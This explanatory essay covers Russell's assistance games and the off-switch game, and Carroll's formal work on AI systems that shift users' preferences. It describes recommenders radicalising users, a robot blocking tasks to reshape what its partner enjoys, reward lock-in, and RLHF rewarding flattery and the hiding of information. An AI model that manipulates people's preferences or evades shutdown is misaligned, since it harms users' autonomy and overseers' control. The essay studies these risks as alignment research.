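# Micah Carroll's work on changing human preferences and Stuart Russell's assistance games

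## Assistance games and the assumption of a fixed human reward

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and an AI system working on the same task. Both receive the same score, which depends on what the person wants, and at the start only the person knows what that is. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, developed the model with colleagues at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). They meant it as an alternative to the usual way of building AI, in which a designer writes down a goal and a machine pursues it. The basic model assumes that what the person wants stays the same throughout the game. Micah Carroll, whose doctoral advisers at Berkeley are Russell and Anca Dragan, studies what happens when people's wants change, partly because of the AI system itself.

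### Russell's case against fixed objectives

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) calls it the "standard model" when people set an objective and a machine optimises it. Most of AI works this way. In reinforcement learning, for instance, the designer supplies a reward function, which gives a number to each thing that can happen, higher the more the person likes it. The machine then searches for the policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) that collects the most reward.

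Giving a machine a fixed objective works for Go, where anyone can state the objective. Russell argues that outside such artificial settings, people are very unlikely to write down what they want completely and correctly. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for each bit of dirt it picks up does best by dumping the dirt and picking it up again. Greater capability makes the problem worse, because a machine with a fixed objective has reason to prevent people from interfering.

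Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* has an example closer to Carroll's subject. Social media companies use algorithms that select content to maximise clicks, and Russell argues that such an algorithm will learn to manipulate users so that their clicking becomes more predictable. His support for this is a 2019 *Wired* article he co-wrote, so the claim is probably best read as a prediction from how these systems work rather than a measurement.

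The same essay restates the three principles of Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible. It is initially uncertain about what those preferences are. Human behaviour, which for Russell includes commands, requests and even inaction, is the ultimate source of information about them.

Uncertainty about the person's reward function makes very little difference unless the machine keeps getting evidence about the person while it acts. A machine that could never learn more might as well average over all the reward functions it considers possible and pursue that average, which puts it back in the standard model.

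### One reward, which only the human can see

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell formalized the idea in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), three years before the book. They called the model cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), and the name "assistance game" came later.

The game has two players, a human H and a robot R. At the start, a random draw sets the state of the world, s, and fixes a reward parameter, θ, which identifies the human's reward function. The human sees θ, but the robot knows only the probabilities behind the draw. At every step, both players see s, the human chooses an action aᴴ and the robot an action aᴿ, and both receive the same reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). A transition rule then produces the next state. The best pair of policies has the highest expected total reward, where later rewards may count for less.

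The transition rule updates only s. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explicitly call the possible values of θ "static reward parameters", and they use the word "static" again to distinguish θ from the changing state of the world. Because θ never changes, anything the robot learns about it early on is still true at the end.

In the worked example, a human wants some mix of paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ, a number between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human goes first and can make two items. The robot goes second and can make 90 of one item or 50 of each. The robot initially treats every value of θ as equally likely, so its average estimate of θ is 1/2.

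Suppose the human makes two staples, and suppose the robot expects a human to do that whenever θ is below 1/3. The robot now thinks θ lies somewhere between 0 and 1/3, with an average of 1/6. For a final decision like this one, the average is all it needs:

| Robot's action | Expected reward before the human moves (average θ = 1/2) | Expected reward after two staples (average θ = 1/6) |
|---|---|---|
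| 90 staples | 45 | 75 |
| 50 of each | 50 | 50 |
| 90 paperclips | 45 | 15 |

So the robot switches from making some of each to making only staples, and expects 75 where it would have expected 50.

The example also shows why the human would want to teach. Suppose θ = 0.49, a very slight preference for staples. A human who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that expects humans to ignore it would interpret two staples as a clear preference and make 90 more, worth 45.9 to this human. If the human made one of each instead, the robot would make 50 of each, worth 50. The human therefore gains about 4 later by giving up 0.02 now. Teaching and learning both follow from the shared reward, so neither has to be programmed in.

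If the human comes to prefer paperclips between the two turns, so that θ rises to 5/6, the robot still makes 90 staples, which are now worth 15. The 2016 definition excludes this case by assuming that θ is fixed.

### Why an uncertain robot accepts the off switch

The best-known result in this line of work concerns shutdown. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stay switched on, since it cannot reach the goal otherwise. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether uncertainty about the reward removes that reason. In their game, the robot has a plan worth U to the human, but only the human knows U. The robot can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off for a reward of zero, or announce the plan and wait, giving the human a chance to switch it off.

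Suppose the robot thinks the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6, because a rational human allows the plan if it is good and stops it if it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that when the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

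The proof assumes that the human knows what the plan is worth and acts on that knowledge. If the robot is certain of U, it has reason to wait only for a perfectly rational human. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. If the human sometimes errs, the robot has reason to wait only when its uncertainty about U outweighs the human's unreliability. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked this out for a robot with a bell-curve belief about U and a human whose errors follow one standard formula. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and error patterns, arguing that the original assumptions are typically unrealistic.

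The theorem also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. A robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and decide for itself. The theorem further assumes that U is fixed before the robot acts, so it does not cover a robot that can change how the human will judge the plan.

### What Russell left open

Russell did not assume that real people have fixed preferences. In *If We Succeed* he describes the objectives a machine should serve as "preferences among lotteries over complete futures". A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability attached to each, and a complete future is the whole course of events from now on. A person therefore ranks entire futures, including what they become in each one. Someone today might give a very low rank to a future in which they are a happy gambling addict, however much they would enjoy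 it as an addict.

Ranking complete futures gives people a say over their own later changes, which a score for the present moment would not obviously do. But the later self ranks complete futures too, so this doesn't settle whose ranking counts after the change. Russell discusses this problem as "plasticity", meaning that preferences seem to change with experience, and asks which human a machine should help: "H2022, H2035, or some time-averaged H". He finds it hard to explain how such changes could be rational, since they leave the future self less likely to do what the present self wants. Still, he doesn't think plasticity is a defect to be removed. Newborns have nothing like an adult's preferences, and he suspects that people pick up many of their preferences from those around them.

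Russell then warns that a machine might subtly influence a person's surroundings and gradually mold the person's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. He compares this to the way culture and propaganda mold people to comply with existing power structures.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* distinguishes the philosophical problem of deciding on behalf of someone whose preferences change from the practical problem of ensuring that AI systems have no incentive to change them. Russell cites papers on several other extensions of the assistance game, including extensions to imperfectly rational humans, humans who don't know their own preferences, and groups of humans, but he lists changing preferences as an open problem.

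### Carroll's route to the problem

Carroll did his doctoral research at CHAI and the Berkeley AI Research lab. A web page from the fifth year of his PhD says he is interested in how people's preferences, values and beliefs change, and how interactions with AI systems may affect them. He wrote his two main papers on this with both of his advisers. The first, from 2022, is about penalising recommender systems for shifting their users' preferences. The second, from 2024, uses the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP), a model in which θ can change and the AI's actions can change it. He has since moved to OpenAI, where he is a member of technical staff in Safety Systems, on leave from his PhD, according to *Tomek Korbak, Micah Carroll*, a mentor page from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The page lists his interests as AI deception, the oversight of AI systems,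 and how well people can monitor them.

Carroll says he is probably best known for his earlier work on collaboration. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait, and serve the soup. By then, agents trained by self-play, meaning against copies of themselves, had beaten human experts at several competitive games. Carroll and colleagues suspected that self-play would fail in cooperative games, where a partner's unexpected move hurts both players.

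They recorded about 16 games between pairs of people on each of five kitchen layouts and fitted a simple model to imitate human play. They trained one agent to cook alongside that model, and others by self-play or within a population of AI agents. Then they paired the agents with 60 people recruited online, each of whom played with only one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the others on three layouts and about as high as the best on the other two. The self-play agents had rigid habits. On one layout they used only the top pot, and would stand waiting for its soup while the human filled the bottom one.

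Both players in this game know that soup earns points, so the study tests models of how people act, not ways of learning what they want. It still ran into a version of the problem Carroll took up later, that people change. The advantage was smaller with real people than in simulation, and Carroll and colleagues guessed that this was because real people, unlike the imitation model, adapted to their partner, learning for example to keep out of the way of an agent that wouldn't give way. The researchers listed "humans who learn" as future work.

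### Assistance games in 2025 and 2026

For years researchers could solve assistance games only in toy settings with fewer than twenty possible goals. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, moved to a building task based on Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The human sees a blueprint of a house, and the assistant has to infer it from what the human builds. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, failed at this task, and in its basic form it produced an assistant that built essentially none of the house. AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict the blueprint and the human's next action, then uses those predictions to plan. With a simulated human, its assistant built 27% of the house and cut the human's building actions from 200 to 158.

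Real people also needed significantly fewer actions when building with the assistant than when building alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human expert and 4.0 for Carroll, who served as a human expert. This is good evidence that assistance games can work beyond toy problems, at least when the goal is to build from a blueprint.

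However, the program picks a house at the start of each episode and keeps that goal to the end. Laidlaw and colleagues also sketch how to train chatbots this way: one language model would play a user with a written task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. They expect less deception, because fooling the user would not fool the judge. But if the user changed their mind halfway through, whether for good reasons or because the assistant talked them into it, the judge would presumably still score the assistant on the original task.

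*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, July 2026) also assumes a fixed human reward, drawing θ once at the start and showing it only to the human. It studies a robot that nobody can correct in time. In its example, a human and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. One target shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The human wants the first shape, but the robot gives it a probability of only 0.2. If the human puts a block at the side, which fits both shapes, a robot that assumes the human is simply building raises that probability to 1/3. It still considers the second shape more likely, so it puts its own block on top and completes the wrong shape. The human could not have avoided this by putting a block on top, because that would also have spoiled the first shape.

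Their remedy is a robot that treats the human's move as a deliberate signal. Someone who wanted the second shape could have put the block on top without losing any reward, so a block at the side points to the first. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that if the human is fully rational and can signal every goal with a different move without losing any reward, the robot becomes certain of θ after one move and the pair then plays optimally. Certainty is harmless there because θ cannot change. If the human later came to want something else, a robot that had put probability 1 on the old goal could not learn the new one by Bayes' rule, which cannot raise a probability of zero.

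## The formal argument that an assistant can shape what it learns

A robot that assumes a fixed θ can mistake its own effect on a person for information about that person. In an illustration that is not Carroll's, a video recommender assigns a 10% probability to Bob liking conspiracy videos. It assumes that he would accept one 90% of the time if he likes them and 10% of the time if he doesn't. It offers one, and Bob accepts. By Bayes' rule, the probability that he likes them rises to 50%. He accepts another, and it rises to 90%.

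Now suppose Bob had no preference for these videos at first, clicked on the first one out of curiosity, and came away wanting more. The recommender does the same calculation. Its 90% estimate may be right about Bob now, but its model contains only one θ, so it infers that he probably liked conspiracy videos all along.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, trace this weakness to the likelihood, which gives the probability of each response under each θ. The robot never observes θ, so it cannot learn the likelihood from data, and designers have to supply it. They usually assume a roughly rational person pursuing a fixed goal, which does not describe responses the robot itself has distorted.

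So far the robot has only made a mistake. Carroll's formal argument is about when a system that maximises reward has a reason to change the person, which is more worrying.

### A model in which the reward function can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in reinforcement learning. An MDP has states, actions, a transition rule and one reward function. The paper's Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP) instead has a set of reward functions, written R(s, a, s′; θ), where s is the current state, a is the AI's action, s′ is the next state and θ specifies which reward function applies. The transition rule uses the current state, the current θ and the action to give probabilities for both the next state and the next θ. An action can therefore change a person's reward function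 as well as the world. The same event can also receive different rewards under different values of θ.

Here θ stands for the person's cognitive state, which includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Carroll and colleagues take a person's reward function to be whatever the best available learning method would infer from that person in their current state. They define θ broadly because existing methods cannot cleanly separate a preference from a mood or a false belief. Some changes in the inferred reward function hardly count as changes in preference, such as not wanting breakfast after just eating one. But researchers who ran the same method on the same person 80 years apart would very likely get different answers.

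The argument depends on three definitions. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have, when each function scores all the steps. A policy influences the person if it gives the possible sequences of θ different probabilities than the inaction policy, which always does nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best under it influences the person.

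These definitions cover both good and bad influence, whether deliberate or a side effect. An AI also influences someone if it keeps them from changing when they would have changed on their own.

### Bob under real-time reward

In the paper's main example, Bob has two possible cognitive states, natural and influenced, and starts in the natural one. At each step, the AI can expose him to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Exposure makes him influenced at the next step, and doing nothing makes him natural. Natural Bob scores doing nothing at 10 and exposure at −100. Influenced Bob scores doing nothing at −100 and exposure at 100.

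Over three steps, the totals depend on which Bob does the scoring:

| Policy | Natural Bob scores every step | Influenced Bob scores every step | Bob scores each step as he is at that step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 30 | −300 | 30 |
| Always expose him | −300 | 300 | 100 |

Natural Bob and influenced Bob disagree about the best policy, so the example is normatively ambiguous. The last column shows what Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward, the sum of R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ) over all steps t. This measure has some appeal, since the person living through a moment seems the right one to judge it. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning already optimise something close to real-time reward. These systems are rewarded for engagement, such as clicks, and users click according to their state at the time.

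Under real-time reward, the best policy depends on the horizon. At a horizon of 2, influence scores −100 + 100 = 0 and doing nothing scores 20. At a horizon of 3, influence scores 100 against 30, and its lead grows by 90 with each further step, because Bob's objection counts only once and his later approval counts at every step. A much stronger objection would only raise the horizon at which influence scores higher. If natural Bob gave exposure −10,000, that horizon would be 113.

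A defender of real-time reward might say that these numbers misrepresent Bob, because if he really minded becoming a conspiracy theorist, he would object in proportion to how long it would last. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting. If natural Bob may adjust his scores to get the outcome he wants, so may influenced Bob, and the two would keep adjusting their scores to override each other forever.

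Real-time reward also adds up scores from different versions of a person as though they were on the same scale. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a person gives 5 to the AI doing nothing and 0 to it influencing them. Once influenced, they give 25 and 20. Both versions want the AI to do nothing at every step, which earns 15 over three steps. Influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Real-time reward therefore favours a policy that both versions reject, because the influenced version gives higher scores to everything. Carroll and colleagues think the AI should respect what both versions want, though one could defend the policy if the scores measured happiness, since the influenced person would then be happier either way.

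### Why changing the horizon doesn't remove the incentive

The paper's Theorem 1 generalises the arithmetic in Bob's case. It covers finite DR-MDPs with two reward functions and no randomness. The person starts with one reward function, only a particular action in some reachable state can switch them to the other, and they can never switch back. If the AI can earn a higher long-run average reward per step after the switch than it ever could without it, then for any sufficiently long horizon, every policy that maximises real-time reward makes the switch. This is because the AI gives up only a fixed amount of reward to reach the switch, while the gain afterwards keeps accumulating. Bob's case falls just outside the theorem because he switches back when the AI does nothing.

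The theorem assumes that the AI can move the person into a state where they are easier to please. Whether real systems can do that to real people is an empirical question.

A short planning horizon rules out any influence that takes many steps, and it leaves less time for other kinds to increase reward. But it also makes a system ignore long-term harm. In the paper's clickbait example, a recommender can serve news or clickbait. Clickbait brings higher rewards at first, but it leaves the user disillusioned, which lowers later rewards. A recommender that plans only one step ahead always serves clickbait to a user who still trusts it, whereas one that plans further ahead serves news.

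According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They warn that a longer horizon might also let a recommender learn to make users addicted, which it could not do in a single step. But lengthening the horizon does not always make influence more worthwhile. In a model they built to show this, influence is impossible at a horizon of 1, possible but not worthwhile from 2 to 5, optimal from 6 to 15, and not worthwhile again from 16 on.

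A system's horizon can also be hard to identify. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that picks each video by predicting how long the user will watch during the whole session, as YouTube's did in 2016. It plans only one choice ahead, but its predictions depend on the recommendations that will follow. They argue that if the company keeps retraining the recommender on the data it generates, and its predictions are accurate enough, the recommender will end up with the same policy as a system that plans over the whole session. They add that real recommenders are more complicated.

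### A robot that blocks the plates

At a reviewer's suggestion, Carroll and colleagues also worked out a thought experiment, without training a robot, in *Overcooked*, the cooking game from Carroll's 2019 study. Each finished dish is worth 25 points and needs three onions and one plate. The human gets a bonus of θ for each onion they put in a pot and 1 − θ for each plate they deliver. Doing either job makes the human like it more, because each onion moves θ halfway towards 1 and each plate halves θ.

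Suppose the human starts at θ = 0 and enjoys only delivering plates. Their bonus is then at most 1 per dish, whereas someone who enjoyed only onions could get 3. A robot that maximises real-time reward therefore has an incentive to block the plates. The human still wants points, so they eventually start on the onions. After three onions, θ has risen to 7/8, so the robot has changed what the human enjoys just by blocking the plates.

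The example assumes that speed doesn't matter, so the delay carries no penalty. If speed did matter, blocking might not be worthwhile in a short game, since the gain is at most 2 points per dish. In a long game, the robot could still make up for the lost time.

### When influence counts as manipulation

Some systems would be useless without an incentive to influence people. For example, a program that chooses the order of maths exercises is supposed to change what students believe. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) use four concepts to describe what might make influence manipulative. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward in training. It has intent if it can be understood as planning how the behaviour will serve some objective, which doesn't imply that it is conscious. Its influence is covert to the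 extent that the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. One proposal they discuss for defining harm is that an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it.

An incentive to manipulate is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. A system with such an incentive may have too little data or training to discover the manipulative behaviour that would be rewarded. An untrained system acting at random could manipulate someone by luck, though this is extremely unlikely. Still, Carroll and colleagues expect training incentives to cause a significant share of the manipulative behaviour that AI systems learn in practice.

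They think manipulation probably has to be covert. Influence that a person knows about is persuasion if they agree to it and coercion if they don't. The robot blocking the plates seems partly coercive and partly covert. Its partner can see that only one job is available, which looks like coercion, but probably doesn't realise that doing this job will change what they enjoy.

Harm is hard to define because people disagree about which changes are bad. Making organ donation the default on a form greatly increases registrations, partly through inertia. Some people consider this beneficial manipulation, while others object that it bypasses deliberation. The 2024 definition of influence avoids this disagreement, but it still needs a baseline of "doing nothing", which for a social media feed could mean random posts, chronological posts, or no platform at all.

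### What happens when θ can change in an assistance game

Carroll and colleagues list cooperative inverse reinforcement learning among the models that assume "one true Markovian reward function" for the machine to learn. "Markovian" means that the reward for a step doesn't depend on earlier steps. Because θ is fixed in that game, no policy influences the human, so no objective can create an incentive to do so. The same is true of the newer games by Laidlaw and colleagues and by Lazarski and Fernández Fisac.

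Everitt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. A robot of this kind cannot tamper with the reward it is trying to learn. If the human's responses matter only as evidence about that reward, the robot's only reason to affect them is to make them more informative. Seeking more informative responses can still go wrong, for example if the robot forcefully interrogates someone about their preferences.

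However, a small change to the game brings the influence incentive back. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues solve the game by converting it into a problem for a single decision-maker, whose hidden state, the pair (s, θ), already includes θ. If a designer makes the model more realistic by letting the robot's actions change θ, but leaves the reward formula R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) alone, the formula scores each step with the human's current θ, which is real-time reward. With Bob's numbers and a horizon of at least 3, the best policy is then to influence him. Because the reward is shared, in the model Bob also wants to go along with this, although he gives the first exposure a reward of −100.

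Carroll and colleagues make the corresponding point about ordinary MDPs. They argue that the most straightforward reading of a model with θ in its state is that it prescribes real-time reward. If one rejects that reading, the model no longer specifies what the AI should optimise.

Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI already knows every reward function the person could have and how its actions change them. The incentive still appears, so uncertainty about θ does not cause it, and more learning would not solve the problem.

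### Would one ranking of complete futures be enough?

Russell could give a good reply, because in his approach people rank complete futures. If Bob, before he sees any conspiracy theories, gives a very low rank to futures in which he comes to believe them, a robot that learns this ranking has good reason not to influence him in that way. On this view, Carroll's changing θ describes temporary states of mind, which Bob's real preferences already take into account.

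Carroll and colleagues prove a result that supports this reply (Theorem 2). For any DR-MDP and any rule for scoring whole histories, there is an ordinary MDP with one fixed reward function and the same optimal policies. To construct this MDP, they let each state record everything that has happened so far, including every past θ. The reward is zero until the end, when the AI receives the score for the whole history.

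But the theorem works for any scoring rule. Each column of Bob's table is a different rule that can become a fixed reward function. The AI scores highest by leaving Bob alone under one rule and by influencing him under the other two, and the theorem gives no reason to choose among the three.

Carroll and colleagues argue that no known method can learn the right rule from Bob. They call this rule his "true reward function", meaning what he would want the AI to optimise across all his different selves, and they doubt that it even exists. Inferring it from ordinary behaviour would require an accurate model of people's errors and inconsistencies. The most common model, in which people usually pick better options but sometimes err at random, is clearly wrong, and Carroll and colleagues cite earlier results that learning people's biases is impossible in general. Researchers could instead try to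 put Bob in a position to judge without bias, but the philosopher Roderick Firth thought that an ideal observer would have to be omniscient, which Bob cannot be.

These arguments are convincing against recovering the true reward function exactly, but weaker against approximating it. On approximation, the paper's main point is that nobody has a compelling method that would scale.

The reply still shows that changing preferences don't make assistance games mathematically inadequate. A designer can keep θ fixed by letting it stand for a ranking of whole histories. A robot in that game could not gain by changing the ranking, and it would score a plan lower for turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist if he ranked such futures low. The ranking can also express directly that Bob objects to being changed. A DR-MDP can express this only indirectly, because its reward functions score states and actions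 but not the change from one θ to another. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

Such a ranking would be hard to learn. With only two possible actions per step, 30 steps allow more than a billion sequences of actions, so the robot would have to generalise from very few of them. It would also have to learn from the behaviour of someone it may already have changed. When Bob accepts a second conspiracy video, the robot has to estimate how much the first video contributed to that choice.

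## Choosing which of a person's reward functions should count

Without a reliable way to learn how a person ranks complete futures, a designer has to decide which version of the person an AI should serve. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that request and order her fast food. The assistant must either refuse, as the earlier Alice wanted, or place the order. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might instead learn to soothe her worries about her health, because that satisfies her more than constant encouragement to eat well. Alice would then be content, but her earlier self might be horrified.

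### Eight objectives and the methods they resemble

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Most of them differ only in which reward function scores each step.

| Objective | Rule | Reason for it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Score each step with the reward function the person has at that step | The person living through a moment should judge it | The AI can gain by making people easier to please |
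| Final reward | Score every step with the reward function the person ends up with | People often judge better in hindsight | Earlier objections count for nothing, so exposing Bob to conspiracy theories pays even at a horizon of 1 |
| Initial reward | Score every step with the reward function the person starts with | Changing the person cannot change the scoring | It can stop people from changing, or push them away from the reward function it serves |
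| Natural-shifts reward | Score each step with the reward functions the person would probably have had by then under the inaction policy | People change without AI too | It gives up on helping people improve on that course, and can still favour harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Maximise real-time reward, using only policies under which θ develops exactly as it would under inaction | It rules out influence by definition | It may leave little to do except nothing |
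| Myopic reward | At each step, maximise the real-time reward for that step alone | An AI that ignores the future cannot plan to change people for later gain | Some influence pays immediately, and the AI is less capable |
| Privileged reward | Score every step with one reward function that the designer considers correct | Some states of mind may be better to judge from | Somebody has to pick it, and serving it can still push the person away from it |
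| ParetoUD | Use a policy that no reward function rates below inaction, and that leaves no room for improvement at no one's expense | No version of the person loses | Inaction may be the only policy that qualifies |

Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD are the paper's own proposals. The other six resemble existing methods or ideas. For example, the penalty in Carroll's 2022 paper uses a natural-shifts baseline. Privileged reward resembles both attempts to correct for people's biases and Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

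Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Which objective it resembles depends on what counts as a step. If each word or word fragment is a step, RLHF is close to final reward, because raters judge a response after reading it all, when it may already have changed their minds. A language model can then get higher ratings by flattering raters, sounding authoritative or hiding information. If a whole response is one step, RLHF is closer to myopic reward, because training usually considers one response at a time. A company would be using something like initial reward if it learned a user's reward function once, then trained a chatbot to maximise it over long simulated conversations.

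Carroll and colleagues call these matches approximate. The matches assume that the system can work out θ from what it observes, that people with the same θ change in the same way, and that training covers every θ. If these assumptions fail, the learned reward function mixes the judgments of different people in different states of mind. Optimising it is then a kind of privileged reward in which the privileged function is an arbitrary mixture of those judgments.

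### How serving the initial reward can go wrong

An AI judged by a person's initial reward function can't raise its score by changing the person's reward function, but Carroll and colleagues show that this isn't enough to make the objective safe. In their example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will come to dislike it.

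Under initial reward, ambitious Derek scores every step, and he scores life as a poet highly, so the best policy is to get him writing and keep encouraging him forever. But this replaces ambitious Derek with an unhappy Derek, who gives each step as a poet −10. His scores add up to −300 over thirty steps, but they don't count, so the best policy would be the same if he gave each step −1,000. Natural-shifts reward gives the same result, because Derek would have stayed ambitious without the assistant.

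Carroll and colleagues count this as a failure. But someone who thinks ambitions matter apart from happiness could side with the assistant, since Derek wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy.

Their other example is harder to defend in this way. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day, but he always drinks one unit less than his target, so he drinks one and scores his situation at −1. An AI can make him anxious about dehydration, which raises his target to three. He then drinks two units, as he originally wanted, so his initial reward function gives this a perfect 0. But Charlie is now one unit short of his new target and worried about it, so he scores his situation at −5.

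Initial reward can also cause reward lock-in, keeping a person at one reward function when they would otherwise have changed. Suppose the AI first meets Bob when he already believes conspiracy theories. It then evaluates every outcome by the reward function of this influenced Bob, so the best policy is to keep exposing him to conspiracy theories. If he lost interest, the AI would pull him back, regardless of what he wanted by then. Periodically relearning his reward function wouldn't necessarily help, because a locked-in Bob would say he wants to stay as he is.

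In the *Overcooked* thought experiment, the robot with real-time reward blocked the plates, but a robot with initial reward has a reason to block the onions. Its partner starts out enjoying only plates. While crossing the kitchen one day, they notice that they could easily drop an onion into a pot on the way back. That would raise the score, but they would also come to enjoy onions and so deliver fewer plates. The robot therefore earns more under its partner's original reward function if it prevents them from ever trying onions.

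Carroll and colleagues adapted the term from "value lock-in", which usually refers to whole societies. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) study societal lock-in in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, with mathematical models and simulations of populations that use AI frequently. They highlight it as a risk when alignment does not adapt to changing norms.

### Influence that every version of the person accepts

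Unlike the objectives that try to remove influence, ParetoUD allows an AI to change someone as long as the result is at least as good as inaction under every reward function the person could reach. Let EUθ(π) be the expected total reward of policy π when reward function θ scores every step. A policy is "unambiguously desirable", the UD in the name, if EUθ(π) ≥ EUθ(inaction) for every reachable θ. Inaction always meets this condition. ParetoUD then picks a qualifying policy that is Pareto efficient, meaning no other qualifying policy is at least as good under every θ and better under at least one.

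For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI could persuade Taylor to do either. Each later version of Taylor would prefer the career they ended up in, but both agree with the undecided Taylor that staying undecided is worst. ParetoUD therefore permits persuasion towards either career and rules out doing nothing. It doesn't rank the two careers. It also never compares one version's scores with another's, so a version of Taylor who gave higher scores to everything would have no extra influence.

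Unambiguous desirability extends the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's test for nudges to policies with many steps. According to Carroll and colleagues, L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if the person is better off afterwards in their own judgment. Pettigrew objects that the nudge might have manipulated that judgment, and suggests asking whether the person approves both before and after.

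The drawback is that whoever likes the default best has a veto. Natural Bob's favourite policy is doing nothing, so he would reject any alternative, and the AI has to leave Bob alone even though influenced Bob gives this the lowest possible score. If the default were a feed already full of conspiracy theories, influenced Bob would have the veto instead.

### How the objectives do in five examples

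Carroll and colleagues worked out the best policy under each objective for Bob, Derek, Charlie, the clickbait recommender and a new character, Diana. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and she doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising, though she would want it to once energised. The table leaves out privileged reward because its results depend on which reward function the designer picks. Each person starts in their original state, and the recommender has a horizon of one or two steps. The judgments in brackets come from the paper.

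| Objective | Bob | Derek | Recommender | Diana | Charlie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Expose him (bad) | Do nothing (good) | News, then clickbait at the last step (good) | Nudge her (unclear) | Do nothing (fairly good) |
| Final | Expose him (bad) | Push him into poetry until the last step (bad) | News (good) | Nudge her (unclear) | Do nothing (fairly good) |
| Initial | Do nothing (good) | Push him into poetry (bad) | Clickbait (bad) | Do nothing (fairly good) | Raise his target to 3 (unclear) |
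| Natural shifts | Do nothing (good) | Push him into poetry (bad) | Clickbait (bad) | Do nothing (fairly good) | Raise his target to 3 (unclear) |
| Constrained real-time | Do nothing (good) | Do nothing (good) | News (good) | Do nothing (fairly good) | Do nothing (fairly good) |
| Myopic | Do nothing (good) | Push him into poetry (bad) | Clickbait (bad) | Do nothing (fairly good) | Raise his target to 4 (bad) |
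| ParetoUD | Do nothing (good) | Do nothing (good) | News (good) | Do nothing (fairly good) | Raise his target to 3 (unclear) |

Final reward gives an odd result for Derek. The AI makes him a poet, then lets him become ambitious again at the last step so that he gives the whole episode a high score.

Only the two cautious objectives avoid a "bad" rating. Serving news is the recommender's default and so counts as inaction, which means that constrained real-time reward recommends inaction in all five examples and ParetoUD in four. Carroll and colleagues say that the judgments are their own and that readers may object to them. They built the examples to expose failures, so the table shows that each failure is possible but not how common it would be.

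ParetoUD's one intervention is to make Charlie anxious, which is strange for an objective meant to protect every version of him. His anxiety comes with a higher target. Under any one reward function, the anxiety is the same for both policies being compared, so it cancels out and only the amount of water matters. Every version of Charlie prefers two units of water to one, yet his score in the moment falls from −1 to −5. ParetoUD ignores any harm from becoming a different version of oneself, because the reward functions in a DR-MDP don't score changes in θ.

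### Same numbers, opposite verdicts

Diana's example is mathematically identical to Bob's. When tired, Diana scores inaction at 10 and a nudge at −100. When energised, she scores inaction at −100 and a nudge at 100. Yet many people would think it fine for a trainer to nudge Diana but wrong for a recommender to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

A formula that uses only the reward functions and the transition rule must give the same recommendation for Bob and Diana, so if both intuitions are right, it cannot get both cases right. Carroll and colleagues admit that the intuition about Diana is disputable, because nudging her may be paternalistic.

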